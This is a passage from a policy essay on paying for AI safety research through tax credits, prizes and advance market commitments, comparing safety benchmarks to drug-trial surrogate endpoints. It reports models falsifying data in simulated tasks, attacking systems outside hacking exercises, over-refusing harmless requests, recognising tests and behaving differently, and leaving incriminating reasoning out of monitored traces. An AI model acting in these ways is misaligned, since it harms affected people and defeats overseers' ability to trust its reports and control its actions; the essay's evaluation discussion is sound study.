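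The harder requirement is that the trials resemble real use. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task and checked whether it falsified the data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, or 0.17 percent. In another 20,000 runs, Apollo's prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. Those 20,000 runs alone would imply an upper bound of 0.015 percent on the falsification rate, less than a tenth of the rate Apollo found with a slightly different prompt.

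The results of two tests of Astra's conduct in hacking exercises differed even more sharply. OpenAI set extremely hard problems and planted a shortcut that required attacking a system outside the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 percent of cases at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, simulated difficult exercises in which the internet seemed to have been left accessible by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into software that other people use. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI cautions that Astra's result in its test does not establish that the model would respect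 every limit in real-world settings.

Repeated runs of one model are less independent than patients are, because every copy has the same weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. An unusual input that makes one copy misbehave will probably make the others misbehave too. Three million runs without that input provide no evidence about how the model would respond to it.

Evidence about an AI model's safety also goes out of date quickly. A drug's molecule stays the same, so later studies can add to earlier ones, but developers keep revising and replacing AI models. Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and for its successor, Mythos 5.1, in September. The Mythos 5 data are still useful, but a developer would need a further argument to apply that model's failure rate to Mythos 5.1.

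Developers therefore tend to describe catastrophic risk in words. By September 2026 Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Such ratings are a reasonable way to report a judgment, but a government could not use them to pay a developer per unit of risk reduced. Few developers have set a numerical target, either. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety policies, and every company got less than 25 percent for defining its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it would accept.

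### What safety benchmarks measure

Most published safety results are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a higher score on a safety benchmark reflects anything besides a more capable model.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Identical rankings would give 100 percent, unrelated ones about zero, and reversed ones −100 percent.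 For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as organ transplants | 33.2% |
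| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A benchmark that correlates highly with general capabilities can still have value, since a model that is better at recognizing moral considerations may well do less harm. But a developer can raise its ETHICS score by training a larger model, which it was going to do anyway, so a subsidy tied to that score would mostly pay for capability research. Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as progress on safety "safetywashing". Sycophancy would make a better target. The more capable models in the study were worse at avoiding it, so a developer that improved its sycophancy score would probably have had to work on sycophancy itself.

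The scoring formula can matter as much as the subject being measured. Ren and colleagues compared two ways of scoring calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with plain accuracy, while a score that isolates the calibration error had a 20.1 percent correlation with it.

The models in that study are now old, but newer work supports its main finding and identifies another problem. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability than with other benchmarks for the same concept. Two benchmarks meant to measure refusal, or two meant to measure bias, often had a correlation near or below zero.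 The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

One example is the accuracy score on the bias benchmark BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. In a typical question, a man and a woman go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may get this wrong because it has learned a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that the score tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracks other bias benchmarks.

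They caution that weak agreement need not mean that the benchmarks are badly made, because a concept such as bias may have several parts. Even so, a government that wants to pay for results would have to decide which part to pay for, and a developer could look for the benchmark on which it happened to do best.

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, have similar problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

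F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690 without reading anything. Five of the 21 real models scored lower.

Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller of the two Llama 3.1 models in the comparison, did best on another benchmark, AgentHarm. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent can score well because it is unable to do the task. The same model was the worst of 18 at recognizing harmless records in R-Judge, clearing only 4 percent of them. Small samples can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and this part of R-Judge with seven models, but a correlation of 0.02 with 18.

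Some safety measures give similar results. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers 134 models, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks of whether a model refuses harmful requests, have a correlation of 0.89. But the models that do well on them tend to do badly on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful. A developer paid for refusals could make its model refuse more requests of every kind. A government would have to consider both kinds of test together to reward real improvement. Models can improve on both. OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones.

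The most encouraging evidence comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a test of 37 alignment behaviors. Models that did well on some of them tended to do well on the rest, which suggests that alignment may be a fairly unified trait that researchers could measure. The paper also cites a finding that honesty, as measured by the MASK benchmark, does not correlate with capability. But all 37 tests used one framework, which could explain some of the correlation between them, since Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicts agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject does.

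### Models that recognize tests

Blinding matters in a drug trial because patients who know they are getting the drug may report feeling better. It matters less for some endpoints, such as tumor size, since measuring a tumor doesn't change it. AI safety tests are more like patient reports, because models can often recognize a test and may behave differently when they do.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. The researchers, two of whom work at AISI, showed each model records of AI conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked questions to find out whether it could tell them apart. The score is the chance that the model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the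 newest model scored highest.

A developer cannot reliably solve this by discarding the runs in which the model mentions being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish tests from real conversations using the internal activity of all six openly available models they studied. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses contained no sign that it had noticed a test, and the internal signal was a poor guide to which responses would mention one. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 also did not always verbalize its awareness of being evaluated.

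Evidence is mixed on whether models that recognize a test also behave differently in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly do both. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) links test recognition to refusal through a shared set of neurons, which would make a model look safer in a test than it is in use. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

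The exercises could also overstate the danger. AISI noted that Astra often considered whether the hacking exercises were simulated. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded that those targets were fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave against real ones.

Evaluators already discount some results because models show signs of knowing they are being tested. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explained why it withheld the full results of tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 opportunities for blackmail and murder. The model had written so often that it was being tested that the company did not trust its behavior to be representative. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a frontier model an alignment assessment for a similar reason. Apollo assessed Astra but found that the model mentioned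 being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. Given those rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment.

More realistic tests help. OpenAI showed a model pairs of records, each containing an original Codex session and its simulation with Astra, and asked which was real. The model picked the simulation 42.6 percent of the time; a perfect simulation would be picked 50 percent of the time. Astra still mentioned being evaluated in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. After OpenAI excluded every task in which Astra or Sol mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer level 3 flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that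 test recognition explains Astra's advantage, although the check misses any recognition that the models did not write down.

Researchers can also adjust the model's internals. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then changed its internal activity so that it behaved during testing as it would with real users. A government that paid for test results could ask for this kind of check, but its auditors would need access to the model's weights.

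### Drug endpoints can mislead too

Medicine also relies on imperfect measures. A surrogate endpoint is a laboratory result or scan that stands in for what patients care about, such as tumor shrinkage in place of longer life. Surrogates make trials faster and smaller, which is especially useful for rare diseases, where a company may never find 2,700 patients. Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval procedure has let companies sell drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate and do further trials later.

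Those later trials often don't show a benefit to patients. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, only 20 (43 percent) had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, and companies had withdrawn 10.

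A surrogate can improve while patients do worse. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with more of these beats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had reduced. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients taking the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

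AI safety benchmarks are best understood as surrogate endpoints. The Astra results may parallel those of the heart drugs, because training can remove the warning signs of a problem without removing the problem. The monitor that counted misconduct in the Codex comparison relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Flags may therefore have fallen partly because the monitor missed more misconduct. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because a monitor can often recognize highly destructive actions without reading the reasoning, and Astra also did better in tests that looked at outcomes.

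The heart trial could expose the mistake because doctors could count deaths. Developers can run a similar check for ordinary misconduct by their models. OpenAI monitors Astra's use of tools after release, so it could compare the rate of level 3 flags in real use with the rate its simulation predicted. Confirming in the same way that a benchmark predicts catastrophe would require waiting for a catastrophe to happen.

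### How much measurement a subsidy needs

Narotzki reports Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's argument that waiting for perfect measures would favor capability work. The record on surrogate endpoints strengthens their case. A government that refused to support AI safety research until it had a reliable endpoint would hold that research to a stricter standard than cancer drugs. That standard would also be stricter than the one for the orphan drug credit, which a company can claim even if its trial fails.

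The argument is weaker for the parts of their program that reward results. Arbel proposes a public leaderboard showing which organizations are first to solve recognized safety challenges, and argues that a company cannot consistently fake the achievement needed to top it. Whether that is true depends on how the leaderboard is scored. On R-Judge, a program that always answers "unsafe" would outscore several real models. Certifying that a product resists deceptive alignment would be even harder, because a deceptively aligned model would behave well whenever it recognized a test.

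Lawmakers would also have trouble judging the research credit afterward, for instance when the advocacy group's version expired. For the orphan credit, they can at least count approved drugs and ask how many patients benefited. For a safety credit, they could count dollars and publications and check whether models had become less likely to delete files without permission, but they would have little direct evidence on whether the money had made a catastrophe less likely. The credit might be easier to evaluate if it explicitly covered research on measurement, such as tests that models cannot distinguish from real use and studies of whether test results predict what happens after release.

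## Paying for results that can be specified in advance

Unlike a tax credit, an advance market commitment needs a contract that describes a successful product before anyone has supplied it. The best-documented case is the vaccine commitment that began in 2009, and its success depended heavily on the product being easy to describe.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion toward a vaccine for poor countries against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and other infections. The World Health Organization estimated at the time that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 young children a year in the developing world. Manufacturers had reason to neglect those countries, because buyers could push the price down once a company had paid for research and factories. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the program,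 call this a hold-up problem in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). The program tried to solve it by committing the money before the companies invested.

The promise needed a specification, which WHO set out in its target product profile (*TPP*). A vaccine had to cover at least 60 percent of the serious infections in the target region, including three named strains. It could require no more than three doses in an infant's first year and had to keep for 24 months in a refrigerator. The manufacturer also had to show that it produced an immune response no worse than that from a vaccine already on the market, so the sponsors could describe a good vaccine partly by reference to an existing one.

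An Independent Assessment Committee decided which products qualified, according to Gavi, the partnership that ran the program and buys vaccines for low-income countries. The committee included experts in public health, contract law and the economics of the vaccine industry. It endorsed the specification in December 2008, and under Gavi's rules nobody else could change it afterward. It unanimously approved GSK's vaccine in April 2010 and Pfizer's that August.

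Each manufacturer promised to supply a set number of doses a year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. In return, it received part of the $1.5 billion, in proportion to its share of the 200 million doses needed each year. In Gavi's example, a company that offers 50 million doses a year earns a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. It collects this as an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly its first 107 million doses, about a fifth of its ten-year total. The company therefore earns up to $7 a dose at first and no more than $3.50 later.

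Linking the money to promised supply mattered because, with a plain subsidy per dose, a company without competitors could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly.

By the end of 2019, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had introduced the vaccines, and the program bought 161 million doses that year, according to Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report*. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccines saved 700,000 lives.

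### How much the commitment caused

Some of those children would have been vaccinated anyway. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows when companies would have developed the vaccines without the commitment, or what they would have charged. Their best evidence is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with global coverage almost five years sooner than rotavirus vaccine coverage did. At the rotavirus vaccine's slower rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. But the two vaccines may differ in other ways. For example, countries may have wanted the pneumococcal vaccine more because the disease kills so many children.

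Gavi's final evaluation, which used three other vaccines for comparison, concluded that the commitment had increased supply and probably raised coverage, despite significant shortages in the early years and weak price competition. It found no evidence that the commitment had accelerated research on new vaccines. MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of Médecins Sans Frontières, blames this on the choice of disease. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and other manufacturers had begun developing theirs before the commitment existed.

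Kremer and colleagues argue that the vaccine was so cost-effective that even a small chance of faster adoption justified the commitment. This is a good defense of the spending, but as a precedent for AI safety, the program mainly shows that a sponsor can get companies to make more of a nearly finished product. AI safety needs inventions more than production capacity, because developers can easily copy a safety technique once it exists. There is little evidence that the commitment produced any inventions.

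### Why a distant product is harder to buy

Kremer and Rachel Glennerster originally proposed such commitments for vaccines that nobody had yet developed, such as one for malaria. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) uses a formal model to show why commitments are harder to design for these vaccines than for ones that are almost finished. The sponsor can examine nearly finished candidates and write terms that admit only good ones, but it can't foresee all the ways in which a vaccine many years away might satisfy the terms and still be of little use. The sponsor also can't reserve the right to reject whatever it dislikes, because companies might then not invest at all for fear of losing their money.

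The economists' remedy is to have the receiving country pay a small part of the price. A country won't pay even a little for a vaccine it has no use for, so the payment acts as a "kill switch". In the model, a company can spend R on research and make a useful vaccine, or skip the research and make a useless one that still meets the terms. F is the size of the fund and β is the share of it that the company can win in bargaining with the sponsor. The company's other profit from a useful vaccine, before research costs, is π. Without a country payment, the company earns

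useful vaccine: π + βF − R

useless vaccine: βF

The fund adds the same amount to the company's earnings from a useful vaccine and a useless one, so the company does the research only if the research cost, R, is no more than the other profits, π, just as it would with no fund. With a country payment, the company earns nothing from a useless vaccine, so it does the research if R is no more than π + βF, where βF is the amount it expects from the fund. Suppose R is $500 million, π is $200 million, and βF is $400 million. Without the country payment, the company earns $100 million from a useful vaccine and $400 million from a useless one. With the payment, it still earns $100 million from a useful vaccine but nothing from a useless one.

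An early contract can also be cheaper, as Kremer and colleagues show, because a company that does not yet know its own production costs cannot use that knowledge to get better terms. They also think distant targets might bring larger benefits overall. So a long wait does not rule out a commitment, provided the sponsor can describe success before knowing the solution and any product meeting the description is worth having.

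The kill switch, which requires a small payment from the customer, would work less well for AI safety. The obvious customer for a safety tool is a frontier developer, and its payment would show only that it wanted the tool. A health ministry buys vaccines for its own population, but a developer does not pay for most of the harm that a catastrophe would do to others. It might buy a tool that made its models look safe and refuse one whose results kept giving it reasons to delay a release. A government could make the payment instead, but only if it already knew which tools were useful.

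### What past alignment prizes bought

AI safety groups have offered prizes since 2017, mostly small ones. The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds until 2019. The rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries and had 6, 5, 2 and 4 winners, according to LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI safety. The organizers thought the prize lacked prestige and found that running it took a lot of their time.

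In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, ran a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which means getting a model to truthfully report information it holds that its users cannot see. For example, a model might predict what a security camera will show. If someone has replaced the camera's feed with a convincing fake, the model may hold information about the swap that the person watching lacks. Training the model to give answers that people judge correct might teach it to report what the viewer would believe instead of the information it holds.

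The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had described so far. If ARC posted a new counterexample during the contest, later entries had to survive that one too. ARC could list ways for a proposal to fail but could not describe a solution. It acknowledged that the rules "aren't fully precise" and said it would award prizes at its discretion. No vaccine manufacturer would have built a factory on those terms, but they suited a contest meant partly to introduce newcomers to the problem.

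The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Nobody won a $50,000 prize, which was reserved for an idea that was new to ARC and especially promising or hard to refute. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, but most of them explored approaches it had already considered.

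The Inverse Scaling Prize, held later in 2022, had a specification much closer to one for a vaccine. The organizers wanted tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger, since such tasks might reveal flaws in how developers train them. Each entry was a set of at least 300 test questions with answers. The organizers ran the questions on several families of models, including private Anthropic and DeepMind models that entrants couldn't use to tune their questions. They also hired people to check the answers. One winning entry redefined π as 462 and asked questions that depended on the new value. Larger models were more likely to use the original value.

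*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that its prize contest drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each, or $55,000 in total. The organizers had offered up to $250,000, including five second prizes of $20,000 and a $100,000 grand prize. They awarded no second or grand prizes because no entry met the criteria, which covered the importance of a task as well as the strength of the trend.

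Some of the winning trends soon reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the 11 tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models that included a larger model than the contest had used. Only four tasks still showed worse performance with scale. On six, performance fell and then recovered, and on one it improved with size. The winners had done what the contest asked, but the organizers could check a trend only on the models they had. A sponsor that bought a safety technique based on tests of current models would likewise risk the results not holding on later ones.

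### Delaney's proposal and the case for more pull funding

In *AI safety prizes* (2026), Delaney suggested several targets for larger prizes and judged computing hardware the most promising. Hardware could help an outsider verify what a data center is doing. For example, a device might make a data center "inference-only", able to run existing AI models but not to train new ones. Governments that had agreed to limit training could use it to check on one another. Delaney proposed either a prize for a working prototype that met targets for cost and quality, or an advance market commitment for a set number of devices.

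Delaney doubts that anyone can describe a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it, in enough detail for a technical prize. One alternative is a grand prize of perhaps billions of dollars, paid only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed with high certainty that alignment was solved. Delaney does not think a single prize at the end is the best approach, because progress will probably come in many steps. Regular prizes for the best papers could reward those steps, but judging them would take a lot of experts' time.

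A panel can use knowledge that nobody had when the sponsor announced the prize. But researchers have to guess what the judges will think, perhaps many years later, and a company will invest less for a reward it can't predict. Delaney adds that entrants may learn to please the judges instead of doing good work. This is a serious danger for the grand prize, because a deceptively aligned model could look like a solution to the panel too.

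Rethink Priorities, a research group, had similar doubts in 2022 after a quick study of alignment prizes worth tens of millions of dollars or more. It identified the lack of a well-specified question as the main bottleneck. It also thought outsiders would hesitate to enter if winning depended only on whether a few alignment researchers liked their proposal. It leaned toward offering prizes for engineering problems where a solution clearly works or doesn't.

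Some advocates of AI safety funding argued in 2026 that the field needs pull funding to grow. Few people know the field well enough to choose between grant applicants, and the AI boom could soon produce far more money than they can allocate. The Center for Global Development mentions forecasts of $37 billion to $100 billion a year in philanthropy over the next few years. Anyone can enter a prize contest without a grantmaker's approval.

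However, a prize saves labor only if checking a result takes less work than choosing whom to fund. ARC assessed 197 proposals and gave away $274,000. For this reason, Delaney favors prizes where a valid solution is easy to verify, but also hopes advanced AI will eventually help with the judging. The Center for Global Development has a list of pull mechanisms worth $10 billion to $12 billion, most of them designed and waiting for funders. The list includes water sensors and a vaccine to reduce methane from livestock, but nothing for AI safety. The omission may only reflect the Center's expertise, but somebody would still have to design the ones for AI safety.

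Prizes can also discourage openness. A team competing for a large award has a reason to hide its early results, so other teams waste time repeating its work. Delaney would offer intermediate prizes for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the winners share what they found.

### What an outsider could check

The table sorts possible deliverables by who could judge them today.

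| Deliverable | Who could judge it | What would remain uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A device that stops a data center from training models | Outside engineers, by trying to train a model and trying to defeat the device | Attacks that nobody tried |
| A machine-checked proof of a stated property | Anyone with a computer | Everything the statement leaves out |
| The hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave | The sponsor that planted it | Whether the same method finds triggers that nobody planted |
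| A monitor that catches a misbehaving model | Outside testers, using a model trained to misbehave | Whether it catches other kinds of misbehavior |
| The most valuable safety research of the year | A panel | Whether the results hold for later models |
| A solution to alignment | Nobody yet, because no one can specify it | Whether a panel would recognize one |

Delaney gives the trigger and the monitor as examples. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have already run a $50,000 contest to find a trigger they had planted in an openly available model. For the monitor, a sponsor would set a minimum reliability and a maximum computing budget. This would make the contract clear but expose it to the weaknesses of safety benchmarks.

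Hardware fits the vaccine precedent best. Governments might need many thousands of devices, so a commitment could pay for manufacturing capacity, which the pneumococcal program did well. The seller could be an ordinary hardware company with no frontier models. But a data center's owner may have strong reasons to defeat the device, and passing a fixed list of tests would not show that the device could withstand a determined attempt. A sponsor could hold back part of the payment for a year and offer rewards to anyone who breaks the device in that time.

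The devices would also be worth little without an agreement to use them. A vaccine protects a child even if the neighboring country refuses to buy it, whereas an inference-only device in one country does nothing to restrict training in another. A sponsor could therefore pay for devices that met the specification but were never installed. The kill switch would help, because if governments had to pay part of the price, the sponsor would find out whether they intended to install the devices.

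### What a proof leaves unproved

A machine-checked proof is the easiest deliverable to verify. The author writes it in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks that every step follows logically, so the sponsor does not have to trust the author or understand the proof.

Take a program f that looks at a picture x and gives it a label, such as "cat". A researcher might prove that

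f(x′) = f(x) whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

This means nobody can change the label by altering each pixel by ε or less. The proof covers every such alteration, including ones nobody would have thought to test.

The proof does not show that the original label was right. A program that labels every picture "cat" has the property for any ε. The proof also does not cover larger alterations, or the program after more training. It applies to a mathematical description of the program, so the guarantee can fail if the real software rounds numbers differently.

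The sponsor can exclude a useless program, such as one that always answers "cat", by adding a condition. Rethink Priorities cites one prize target that requires near-perfect resistance to manipulated images without any loss of average performance. The "cat" program would fail the performance requirement.

Such conditions are much harder to write for the dangers that worry safety researchers most. A developer might prove that an AI agent cannot write files outside one folder. That would be useful, but the agent could still put malicious code in the folder and persuade someone to run it. To prove that a model never deceives its users, a researcher would first need a mathematical definition of deception that covers what the model knows as well as what it says. ARC ran its contest to make progress on part of this problem. Until someone finds such a definition, a sponsor cannot put it in a contract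 and can only fund the search for it, through a grant or a tax credit.

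## Deciding which spending counts as safety research

A tax credit lets a government pay for safety research without specifying a result, but the tax authority must then identify that research in a company's accounts. A grantmaker can turn down a weak proposal. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists questions for governments and charities to consider before backing a line of research, including how promising it is, whether it might do harm and whether the institution is well placed to do it. The IRS would consider none of these questions and would pay the same rate on every dollar that met the legal definition.

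Clinical testing of a designated drug produces a protocol, patient enrollment records and hospital invoices. AI safety research produces code, logs of computing jobs and internal reports, but capability research produces the same kinds of records.

### One experiment with two purposes

In training from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model. The developer trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjusts the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Developers use this method both to make models refuse dangerous requests and to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that customers will pay for.

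Suppose a developer spends $30 million on a round of feedback, and a tenth of the comparisons involve dangerous requests. It could honestly claim $3 million as safety research, or it could claim the full $30 million, because a model trained only on the dangerous requests might learn to refuse everything.

Interpretability research is also hard to classify as safety or product work. If a team finds internal signals associated with false answers, it could use them to detect deception, and a product team could use them to make the model more accurate. In robustness testing, engineers may run one set of unusual inputs and find both a trick that extracts weapons instructions and a formatting error that makes the model misread invoices. They might fix both in a single training run.

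*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns against treating safety and capability as opposites, since greater capability has mixed effects on safety. It proposes that safety researchers aim to improve safety relative to capability. A tax rule based on this aim would exclude a feedback round that improved both equally and include a deception detector that left general ability unchanged. But developers wouldn't know whether a project qualified until they finished it, and the IRS would need a trustworthy measure of safety. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety evaluations report their correlation with capability. Developers could include that figure in their tax claims, which would expose the weakest claims, but many interpretability projects don't produce a benchmark score.

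Computing power is just as hard to classify. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer that splits its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. It discusses an AI Futures Project proposal to set a minimum share for safety research. A government enforcing that minimum would need the same definition of safety research as one offering a tax credit, and a developer could meet the minimum by reclassifying an existing computing job as safety research.

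### The research credit that developers already have

The general research credit in section 41 doesn't require separating safety research from other research. It covers part of what a company spends on researchers' wages, supplies, some contract research and rented computers, according to The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot*. Companies can also once again deduct domestic research costs immediately, as Bloomberg Law's *OBBBA Restores R&E Expensing, Alters Multinational Tax Strategy* (2026) explains.

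Companies can calculate the credit in several ways. The United States Tax Court's *United Therapeutics Corporation v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2023) sets out a common one:

credit = 14% × (X − A/2)

Here X is this year's qualifying spending and A is the average for the previous three years. An extra dollar of research earns the company 14 cents of credit now. It also raises the average for each of the next three years, which reduces the credit by about 2.3 cents a year, so the company keeps about 7 cents over the four years.

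Americans for Responsible Innovation wants its 25 percent safety credit to "complement existing R&D incentives", but it's unclear from its memo whether a company could claim both the safety credit and the existing research credit for the same dollar. If it could, relabelling a dollar of capability research as safety research would earn an extra 25 cents. If it had to choose, as drug companies must between section 41 and the orphan credit, it would give up 14 cents of existing credit to get 25, and the gain of 11 cents would still be enough reason to argue for the safety label.

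Even when the label is clear, the size of a tax credit can depend heavily on how it is calculated. The drug company United Therapeutics claimed both the research credit and the orphan drug credit for 2014, but left its orphan drug trials out of the three-year spending average used to calculate the research credit under section 41. The IRS put them back in, which raised the average from $22.6 million to $49.3 million and cut the research credit from $2.80 million to $1.59 million. The two sides accepted the same spending figures and disagreed only about which of them belonged in the average, and the Tax Court agreed with the IRS.

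Wages are harder to divide between safety and other work than invoices are. If an employee spends at least 80 percent of working time on qualifying research, the whole salary counts, according to The Tax Adviser's *The Orphan Drug and Research Tax Credits* (2014). Below 80 percent, only the actual share counts. If Congress applied this rule to a 25 percent safety credit, a company would receive $187,500 for an engineer who earned $1 million and spent 75 percent of the year on safety. At 80 percent, it would receive $250,000, so a small change in the engineer's timesheet could raise the credit by $62,500.

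IRS examiners look closely at salaries claimed for the R&D tax credit. Bloomberg Government's *Can Soaring Tech Salaries Still Qualify for R&D Tax Credits?* describes them checking whether a "Chief AI Scientist" ran experiments or mostly recruited staff and set strategy. They also want records, made at the time of the work, that connect pay to specific research. These checks can establish that someone did research, but for a safety credit the examiner would also have to establish what the research was for.

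### OpenAI's request on computing

A 1989 regulation allows the research credit for a rented computer only if someone else owns and operates it, it is off the company's premises, and the company is not its primary user. The Treasury wanted to stop companies from renting their own machines back to themselves. In 1989 many customers might share one mainframe. An AI developer today may reserve a large block of chips in a cloud provider's data center for its sole use, which could make the developer the primary user and disqualify the rental from the credit.

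In June 2026 OpenAI asked the Treasury to modernize the rule. Bloomberg Tax argues that exclusive use differs from ownership, and that the Treasury should normally treat a developer as buying a service if the provider owns, runs and maintains the equipment and bears the risk that it loses value. The Tax Adviser adds that the research credit rules define neither "computer" nor "primary". Even if "primary" means more than half of the use, a cloud customer may not know which servers it used or who else used them.

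The request is reasonable as a matter of tax law, but granting it would make a safety credit less effective at steering research. A dollar of rented computing earns nothing under the present rule. If a new safety credit covered computing, that dollar would earn 25 cents when spent on safety and nothing when spent on capability. If the Treasury also granted OpenAI's request and companies had to choose between the credits, the capability dollar would earn 14 cents. The advantage for safety would then fall to 11 cents, as would the reward for relabelling capability work as safety.

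Data centers can log each job, the chips it used and how long it ran, which gives an auditor a more reliable record than an engineer's memory of the past year. The auditor would still need other evidence to find out why the developer ran the job.

### What firms do when a label is worth money

The most detailed evidence on relabelling comes from China. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a program that taxed high-tech companies at 15 percent instead of the usual 25 percent. From 2008 onward, a company qualified only if it spent a minimum share of its sales on research: 6 percent for small firms, 4 percent for medium-sized firms and 3 percent for large ones. A large firm that raised its research spending from 2.9 to 3 percent of sales could therefore get the lower rate on all its profits.

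The researchers used tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Far more companies than expected reported research spending at or just above the minimum for their size. The researchers used the rest of the distribution to estimate what these companies would have reported without the program. In 2011, the program raised reported research spending by about 25 percent among large firms near the threshold, 17 percent among medium-sized firms and 10 percent among small ones.

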